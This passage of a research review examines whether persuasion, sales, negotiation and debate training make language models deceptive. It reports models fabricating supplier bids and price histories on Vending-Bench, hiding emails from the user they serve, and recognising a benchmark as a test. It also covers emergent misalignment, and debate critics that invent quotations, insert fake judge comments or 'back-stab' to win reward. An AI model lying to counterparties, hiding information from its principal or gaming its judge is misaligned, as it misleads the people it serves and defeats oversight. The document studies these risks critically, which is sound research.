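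In both this study and the courtroom experiment, the model became less honest even though training penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. A model that starts out honest may still be honest with its users, but neither its original habits nor the penalty kept it honest with the other side.

Liu and colleagues' results show how closely a negotiating buyer's training followed the terms of its reward, though they didn't measure the buyer's honesty. Before training, the buyer exceeded its budget about 10% of the time. The reward deducted a full point for this, and within a few rounds of training the buyer had almost stopped. There was no penalty for misstating the budget. In one test, the trained buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product. It opened at $10, rose to $30 and told the seller it could "go no higher". The seller accepted. The untrained model opened at $50 and then offered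 the whole $56.

One bluff isn't enough to tell how often the trained buyer lied. The commercial incentive to train this way is strong, because the trained buyer, a model with 30 billion parameters, earned an average reward of 0.77, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.40.

### Competing for an audience

Listeners who can choose between two persuaders might reward the more honest one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models compete for customers, voters and social media readers. Twenty simulated people read two versions of a message, gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the winning messages. A second method also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

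The table shows the percentage of messages that a grading model flagged as misleading.

| Task | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling electronics | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Selling electronics | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election campaigning | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election campaigning | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
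| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Some of the changes are easy to miss. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing gave no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

These effects are much smaller than the ones in the courtroom, and one is in the opposite direction. The paper's headline figures make them sound larger because those figures are relative increases. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

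El and Zou also tested the sales messages on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description 56.2% of the time, so some of what the model learned from simulated customers works on real people too. Training added misleading claims to only about one description in 300, so deception can explain very little of that lead. Most of the improvement must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for the grader to flag.

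Training that rewards only outcomes seems to produce more deception when deception brings more reward. In the courtroom, an invented fact could decide the case, and the juror had to believe it. When a shopper compares two descriptions of a phone charger, less depends on any single claim.

### Claude Opus 5 and the vending machine

All of these experiments trained small models. The closest evidence for leading models comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents running businesses. The test puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores only its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers and negotiate with them.

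Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids while setting a record in a vending test in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that three newer models also deceived suppliers.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
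| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up supplier bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments as a matter of policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Not every model behaves like this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception the company had seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors. Opus 4.8 also performed worse than its predecessors, but Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. These models differ in too many ways for a comparison of their balances to show whether deception raises earnings.

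Vending-Bench tests models without training them, so it can't show where the deception came from. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave when their training environments have rewarded misbehaviour, and then justify it to themselves. That fits the experiments on small models. But outsiders can't see which environments Anthropic or OpenAI used, and an instruction to make as much money as possible might explain the results on its own.

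Models may also realise that the suppliers aren't real. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) described how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. A model that lies to a supplier it believes to be fictional might treat a real one better, but a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test might treat a real one worse.

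### Do real buyers punish pressure that simulated ones reward?

If real people refuse to buy from pushy or dishonest sellers, training on real sales should discourage some of these methods. Models trained on simulated listeners may be learning that pressure works better than it does on real people.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared real and simulated customers using a collection of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and 793 of them paid. Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them with customers who later paid, and chose up to three points in each. At each point, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Chen also had a language model label both the real and the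 simulated message by how close the customer seemed to buying.

The simulated customers matched real buyers well but misrepresented the people who never bought. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much it cost. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The gap also depended on what the sales agent had just done:

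| Agent's last move | Considering: real | Considering: simulated | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

A model trained on these simulated customers would greatly overestimate how well pitching works. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because this made it more resistant in general, even when it was simulating people who went on to buy.

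The figures don't establish Chen's further claim that pressure loses real customers. After a push to close, real customers resisted more often than after a neutral question, but they also considered buying far more often. The agent chose when to push, and probably did so when a customer already seemed interested. Only an experiment that varied the pressure at random could separate its effect from that of the customer's existing interest. The data also come from a single service, in a setting where people often refuse indirectly.

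The largest trial with real buyers doesn't settle the question either. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports on Javo, a sales agent made by the company he founded and runs. Javo learned from 4.6 million real commercial conversations. Part of its training favoured replies followed by a booking or a sign of interest over replies after which the customer stalled or left. Javo therefore had the signal that Chen's simulated customers fail to give.

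Between May and September 2026, 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites were randomly assigned to Javo, to an agent running GPT-5.2, or to no AI agent. Some sites also offered human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, 21.6% more bought something or became a sales lead with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Product returns and complaints did not rise. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's.

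Tannenbaum also trained Javo on 34,000 examples of keeping to a shop's policies and product facts, and both agents had instructions and filters against false urgency, false scarcity and invented reviews. Although Javo appears to have learned to sell without learning to deceive, the trial can't show whether such tactics would have helped the agents sell, because no visitor met a version that was free to use them.

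Before the trial, Tannenbaum used simulated customers to test a version without the 34,000 examples. It scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling, compared with 7.01 for the finished Javo, a difference that could be due to chance. The unrestrained version was much worse at following shop policies and completing account tasks, with a success rate of 58% compared with Javo's 73%.

The trial had no independent review, and some of its results are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor with Javo was 10.0% higher than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2. If both figures are right, adding a GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%, which would be surprising for an agent with the same tools and product information as Javo.

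Unlike simulated buyers, real ones can punish a seller by returning the product, complaining or shopping elsewhere next time. The bargaining models had no memory of earlier deals, and the courtroom game ended after three rounds. A developer could include returns and repeat purchases in the reward. But buyers can punish only what they notice, and people are poor at noticing a persuader's false claims. Training on real sales might therefore remove clumsy pressure but leave deception that customers don't detect.

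## Does narrow persuasion training become a general tendency?

Models that learned to fabricate as courtroom prosecutors also fabricated when selling houses, but in both settings someone had told them to persuade. A model with a general tendency would also try to change its user's mind in conversations where nobody had given it a side to argue.

The most direct test of this is *Emergent Persuasion*, the December 2025 study by Chang and colleagues.

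### A model trained on honest arguments

Chang and colleagues removed the deceptive arguments and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the remaining 1,014. In each training example, the user stated a claim and the model replied with an argument for it.

The test used the 600 claims, in six categories, from the benchmark by Kowal and colleagues, but left out the benchmark's instruction to persuade. After a simulated user rejected a claim, a judge model decided whether the trained model's first reply tried to persuade the user to accept it.

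The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen on "evil" replies, meaning stereotypically harmful answers to ordinary requests. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim.

| Type of claim | Before training | Trained on honest arguments | Trained on "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
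| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on honest arguments also raised the rate from 59% to 72% on harmless opinions, such as whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled. The rate hardly changed on controversial subjects, going from 78% to 77%.

One of the harmful claims was that you should kidnap and torture someone's relative to get what you want. The simulated user said this was wrong, and the original model agreed. The trained model called the user's view "deeply troubling". It wrote that kidnapping and torture are illegal and immoral, but suggested that they might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm.

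That reply is alarming, but the overall pattern doesn't look like malice. The copy trained on "evil" replies argued for most of the harmful acts, and its rate of defending harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. The copy trained on honest arguments became more argumentative, sometimes on the wrong side, but it argued for very few harmful acts and defended harmless facts slightly more often than before.

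### How far to trust the result

Each category has 100 claims, so the 4% for harmful acts is about four claims. Chang and colleagues report no error bars. If we treat the claims as a random sample, the rise on conspiracy theories is much too large to be due to chance, but the rises on human control and on harmful acts could both be. They also trained the model only once, and a second run with a different random seed might have given different figures.

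It is also unclear what the judge model counted as an attempt to persuade. By the judge's count, the original Qwen tried to persuade users on 78% of controversial claims, yet Chang and colleagues say it typically gave balanced answers. The judge may have counted some replies that only mentioned reasons for the other side. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in nearly every ordinary reply they examined, so a count of attempts depends heavily on how strictly the judge defines one. Kowal and colleagues checked their judge against people's judgments, but Chang and colleagues didn't repeat that check after removing the instruction to persuade.

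An attempt to persuade isn't always bad. When a user denies a harmless fact, a good assistant should try to correct them, and the original model tried to 91% of the time. The study also didn't measure whether the attempts changed anyone's beliefs, and a small model's arguments for kidnapping may not convince anyone.

The judge missed some persuasion because it counted only arguments in favour of the claim, and the trained model often took a firm stand against it. The model's replies on controversial subjects could therefore have become more one-sided even though its score on them did not change.

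The experiment also had no control model trained for the same length of time on balanced or unrelated answers. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless, which might be enough to explain the four harmful claims.

The training format is another reason for doubt, because every example paired a claim with an argument for it, and none showed a user who wanted information, a balanced answer or no argument at all. The model may simply have learned to argue for any debatable claim that comes up.

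This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that argued for every claim put to it would have defended far more than four of the harmful claims. But it may explain much of the rise on conspiracy theories. Users would still be worse off with a model that had this habit, though the fix might be simple, since a developer could add training examples in which a user mentions a claim and gets a fair answer.

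### Insecure code and the teaching version

The best-studied case of narrow training changing a model's general behavior is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

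Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. The model did not become broadly misaligned. They reasoned that a well-meaning assistant could have given those answers to such requests, so training on them would not teach the model to be malicious.

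*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests. They learned to produce the code without becoming malicious in general.

This supports the character account's prediction that training on op-eds written at a user's request should be fairly safe.

But in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the user only stated a claim and the model argued for it, which teaches the model to argue without being asked. The experiment would be better evidence about ordinary persuasion training if each prompt began "Write a persuasive case for the claim that". If the trained model then argued for conspiracy theories about 23% of the time, as it did before training, the missing request would explain why the rate originally rose to 59%. If the rate still reached 59%, persuasion learned from explicit requests would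 be generalizing too.

The teaching version is also less safe than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues used it to train seven copies of GPT-4.1. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%.

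They call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

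With persuasion training, the equivalent cue could be any sign that the user wants to win an argument. Suppose a user asks for a letter persuading her landlord to lower the rent, and then asks whether the law is on her side. She now needs an impartial answer, but the conversation still resembles the training data. A model that slanted its answers only in conversations like this would pass a safety test that used only neutral questions.

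### Bad characters and nearby prompts

On the character account, emergent misalignment happens because narrow training strengthens a bad character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

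The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It produced 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and amplified each one in the original GPT-4o. They then chose the ten with the most control over misbehaviour.

The strongest of the ten responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

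Wang and colleagues found the same spread after reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without giving it any examples to copy, and it became misaligned in several subjects. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. This matters for persuasion because negotiation and sales training often gives a model only a score, with no examples to copy.

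OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) turns the finding into a question developers can ask about any task: "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on"? For Chang's 1,014 honest arguments, the answer is probably a keen debater, who might be tiresome to talk to but isn't malicious.

The difference between the two trained models in Chang and colleagues' table fits this account. Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They amplified the original Qwen's internal patterns for evil, flattery and making things up. The model took on each trait, but it didn't consistently try to persuade users more often. Even amplifying a pattern built from examples of persuasion attempts made little difference.

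That might mean that a model's readiness to argue has little to do with an evil character. It might also mean that amplifying a pattern affects a model much less than training does. The model with the amplified "evil" pattern argued for none of the plainly harmful claims, while the one trained on "evil" replies argued for 82% of them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They reject the idea that training switches a model to a generally evil character. Before training, they measured how far a model's internal activity on each of 822 user prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. After training, the prompts that had been closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73,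 where −1 would mean that the closer of any two prompts always drew the more harmful answer. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

Training data written as code caused about half as much misbehaviour as the same content written as advice. Li and colleagues also found that an internal direction linked to misbehaviour in one model may not reduce misbehaviour when removed from another. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

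The two explanations lead to different advice about persuasion training. If the model's character matters most, honest training data should be a good safeguard. If resemblance to the training prompts matters most, even honest data could make a model argumentative whenever a user states an opinion, because the training prompts did the same.

Chang's results don't show which explanation is right. Harmless opinions are probably the closest match to the training claims, but the rate for them rose by only 13 points, compared with 36 for conspiracy theories. Both explanations may be partly right. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a bad character that appears only in contexts like those it was trained on, which would explain why their models behaved well until something in the prompt matched the training data.

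### Dishonest examples in the training data

Real persuasion data will often be less honest than Chang's. Sales calls and campaign speeches contain exaggerations, and some contain lies. A model that learns from a few such examples might become dishonest in other conversations too.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics and wrong medical advice, then measured whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one scenario, a customer asks about a company's product that is under investigation for harmful substances. A model counts as dishonest if it knows about the problem but says the product is healthy.

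Training on data that wasn't about selling anything lowered the honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about facts it had been given, the score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 when the model was trained on wrong mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 when it was trained on wrong medical advice.

Small amounts of bad data also lowered honesty scores. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of an otherwise normal dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%.

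But the results were uneven. Training on wrong mathematics improved Llama's score on questions about disinformation. On a second benchmark, Llama deceived in 34.5% of cases after training on severely wrong medical advice, compared with 22.2% after training on correct advice, while training on the most blatantly insecure code left the rate at 26.8%, almost the same as the original model's 26.9%. Llama also seemed to deceive less often when 5% of its training data was bad medical data than when none was. One of this benchmark's five categories appears to have only about 16 questions, so small changes may be noise.

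Wang and colleagues found that the share of bad training data needed to misalign a model depends on the subject. Models became misaligned when 25% of their health examples were wrong, whereas 75% of code examples had to be insecure. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which the usual tests showed no misbehaviour.

Chang and colleagues were right to remove the deceptive arguments, which made up about 22% of their original dataset, because otherwise nobody could have told whether the model had learned from the persuasion or from the lies. But many developers won't check their data so carefully. Training a second copy of the model on all 1,294 arguments would test whether it also starts lying to users.

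Further training on good examples can undo much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal by training it on 120 examples of secure code. But some misalignment can remain. After training on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour, Dubiński and colleagues' models still gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

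### A trained persuader that gave its money away

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to persuade were bad at holding their ground. If the training had taught them to win people over, they should have been good at this too.

In the researchers' game, one model asks another for money for a good cause. The other model has $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible, although it may donate if it thinks that is reasonable. Fifteen models played each other in both roles, for 1,049 games in total. They included Qwen3-8B and a copy of it that the researchers had fine-tuned on 8,000 persuasive dialogues.

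| Qwen3-8B holding the money | Original | After persuasion training |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given away | 12.4% | 83.5% |
| Chance of giving something on its first turn | 14% | 71% |
| Average amount given on its first turn | $4.71 | $29.78 |

The trained copy wasn't clearly better at asking for money, either. It got 19.8% of the other side's money on average, compared with 9.1% for the original. But in half of the original's 70 games as the asker, a technical failure ended the game on the first turn, and these games counted as zero. Without those games, the original's average would be about 18%, so the training seems to have added little persuasive skill in this game.

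The training data may explain why the copy gave in so easily. The assistant did the persuading in every dialogue, so it almost never had to refuse anything. The researchers had also added a short, sympathetic opening to most of its messages. Training on these dialogues may have made the copy warm and agreeable, and less likely to refuse.

This fits with another of their experiments, in which they trained a smaller model on 842 messages from games where the holder had kept all its money. The share of money the model gave away fell from 94.8% to 1.0%.

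The main result has some weaknesses. The researchers used one set of training data and didn't test a version that included refusals. They also ran the original model through an online service but ran the trained copy in compressed form on their own machines. A second model trained on the same dialogues gave away 43% of its money, but they had no matching original to compare it with.

Still, the finding doesn't fit well with a general tendency to persuade people. Chang's model contradicted its users more often after persuasion training, while this one gave in to almost anyone who asked. Each change resembles the model's training data, which consisted of arguments for claims for Chang's model and friendly dialogues without refusals for this one. The two models seem to have learned specific habits from their examples rather than a new goal of persuading people.

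This kind of transfer could also harm users. Suppose a company trains a model to sell and then has it manage a customer's travel budget. If an airline's agent suggests an upgrade and the model agrees at once, the customer loses money even though nobody has manipulated her. A test that measures only manipulation of users would not detect this.

### Is there a single tendency to manipulate?

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, question whether models have a general tendency to manipulate, as we have assumed so far. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six tasks. In each task, they varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to allowing it), the rewards, and how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed.

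| Task | What they measured | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 tokens | Overstating how much the tokens are worth to you | Penalty for lying |
| Paying into a shared fund | Keeping tokens back from the group | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Jurors' starting views |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | Quality of the product |
| Choosing a candidate | Overrating a favoured candidate | Quality of the candidates |
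| Sorting email | Hiding messages on one topic from the user | Instructions |

The models ranked in different orders on different tasks, whereas the order should have been roughly the same if some models were simply more manipulative than others. The rank correlation between pairs of the first five tasks averaged 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The model that defended false claims most successfully in debate gave buyers the fewest misleading answers.

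These figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only six models, changing one model's rank can shift a correlation considerably. The debate task also measures how far jurors changed their views, which is closer to skill than to disposition, and there is no reason why the best debater should also be the most dishonest seller. The rankings come from the condition where instructions allowed manipulation, so they don't show which models would manipulate without permission.

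The study also didn't train any of the models. Persuasion training might still make a particular model more manipulative on every task, even if the tasks that elicit the most manipulation differ from model to model.

The email task comes closest to testing the worry that a model will manipulate its users, because the model works for the person it may deceive. The model sorts 20 messages for a product manager, while hidden instructions say that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, will count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid messages on that topic. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of hiding them was 72 percentage points higher than its rate for other messages when the instructions allowed it, and still about 20 points higher when the instructions said that a message's topic must never affect how the model handled it.

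Yet Llama had the lowest rate of lying in the token game, at 9.5%, slightly below Claude's 11.9%. A developer who measured only how honestly the two models bargained would have judged them about equally safe. The email task would therefore be a good test of persuasion training. Researchers could run the task on a model before and after teaching it to negotiate, and see whether the model hides more from the person it works for afterward.

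## Do debaters trained to convince judges become better at misleading users?

Researchers developed debate training to make models more honest, even though it rewards them for winning arguments. Whether it also makes them better at misleading users is unknown, because no published study appears to have trained a model to debate and then measured how it treats ordinary users. The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI judges, and on people who had to decide whether a single AI adviser was right.

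### Why an opponent should make honesty pay

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way for people to supervise AI on questions too hard for them to check. They proposed a game:

1. Two models see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

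In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because each debater had a reason to mention whatever the other left out.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

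Suppose an honest answer convinces a judge 70% of the time and a clever false one 80%. If one model argues alone, training favours the false answer. Now suppose an opponent exposes three quarters of the false answers that would have convinced the judge, and also persuades the judge to reject half of the honest ones. The false answer then succeeds 20% of the time and the honest one 35%, so training favours the honest answer.

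A user who asks a chatbot a question usually has no opposing debater to challenge the answer, so the effect on users depends largely on what the model learned from losing debates when it defended false answers. It may have learned to give answers that stand up to criticism, which would help users. Or it may have learned that lies fail when somebody is there to expose them, which would give it no reason to be honest with a user who has no one to do that.

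Irving and colleagues expected developers to drop the debate after training and have the model answer directly. During training, the model had to commit to an answer before hearing any objection, so the habit of giving defensible answers could well carry over. But it also practised defending its answer against someone who disagreed, and it could do the same when a user disagrees.

### Consultancy, where one model argues alone

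To test whether having an opponent matters, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In most versions, the researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. A user is in much the same position as this judge, although a good assistant is right far more than half the time.

Two studies from 2024 made this comparison with models that are now old. Both used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had the debaters write several arguments and used the most persuasive one, rather than training them. Debate led judges to the right answer more often than consultancy did, and its advantage grew as the debaters improved.

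In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the judge, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Since the consultants were wrong half the time, the judge must have been right less than 60% of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model to debate each other, favouring speeches that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. They trained a separate copy as a consultant, which argued without an opponent. They also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to make it less agreeable.

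| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, scored separately | 72% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge scored nine points higher with a debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came from reading a case for each side. Rebuttals added little, and the judge did just as well with one-turn debates in which nobody could reply. These results give little support to the idea that debate works because lies are easy to refute. They also suggest that a user could get most of the benefit by asking a second model to argue the other side.

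Training raised the debaters' win rate from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 points more accurate. The consultant, which had no opponent, went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote much less, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated its first.

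The researchers then tested the debaters and consultants with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained with. Across different stages of training, the debaters' success with GPT-4o was almost perfectly correlated with their success with the training judge, at 0.98. For the consultants, the correlation was 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters learn generally useful arguments, while consultants learn what happens to work on one judge.

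Arguments full of evidence are better for users than empty repetition, but a model that has learned to persuade new listeners can probably persuade users too, even when it is wrong.

### How often a lone adviser misleads people

Experiments with people show how much harm a persuasive adviser can do when nobody argues back. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true. They then talked to GPT-4o, acting as either a consultant or a pair of debaters, and judged the claims again. They could ask questions, and GPT-4o could cite sources.

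Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly where it was, at 60.0% compared with 61.4% before. The average for consultancy hides large movements in both directions:

| Person's first answer | Side the consultant argued | Share who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

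When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only about half of the people who had started with the right answer kept it. Among those with mainstream views, only 39.5% did. Some would have changed their answer anyway, since about one in ten people gave up a right answer even when the consultant agreed with it. People resisted consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, but not enough to protect them from being misled.

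A newer study found a similar pattern with a stronger model and less familiar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In experiments with 507 people, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The change under consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant.

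The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, which weakens this comparison. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models were the judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. This matters because an AI judge usually decides which debater gets the reward in training, since human verdicts are too slow and expensive for most training.

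Neither study trained its advisers to debate, so the results show how vulnerable people already are to a one-sided adviser, but not whether debate training makes that adviser more dangerous.

### What the critic learns

Two teams have recently used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics problems, with one copy of a model proposing solutions and another criticising them.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model with and without a critic. Without one, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions, written as if by the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

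With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits. Its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. This is the best evidence that an opponent can make the answers users see more honest.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but attacking them earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every game by writing at length.

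In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic "may lie" and compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

That would be more reassuring if the critic were a separate model, but the network that gives users its first answer has also learned to invent quotations. Which behavior a user sees may depend on what she asks. A plain question resembles the proposer's task, while a request to check her own solution is closer to the critic's. If she disputes the model's answer, she invites a rebuttal, and the model learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals to the weakened judge.

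Nobody has checked whether debate training makes models better at misleading users. Researchers could have people show a model a mix of right and wrong solutions before and after debate training, and count how often it invents a flaw. Comparing it with a copy trained only on correct answers would show whether debate caused any change.

Kenton and colleagues found that models trained to satisfy a judge kept more of their reward on new problems than a model trained on correct answers did, so such habits might spread easily. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. But the judge stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the habits would carry over to new listeners.

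The other team, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), saw even clearer manipulation. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, they trained a Qwen model with a small Llama model as the judge. In the longer debates, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in strong, emotive language in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers call this the "back-stab strategy". The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the solutions kept improving. The researchers show only one training run for each version of the game, but say that their other experiments were consistent with these runs.

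#### Does the critic need training?

Much of this problem would disappear if developers could get the benefits of debate without rewarding the critic for winning. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested this by sampling many solutions and critiques and picking the ones that did best with the judge, as a simpler stand-in for training. On coding problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but picking the most effective critiques brought almost no further gain.

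Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a single critique, without rebuttals or training, gave most of the benefit. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

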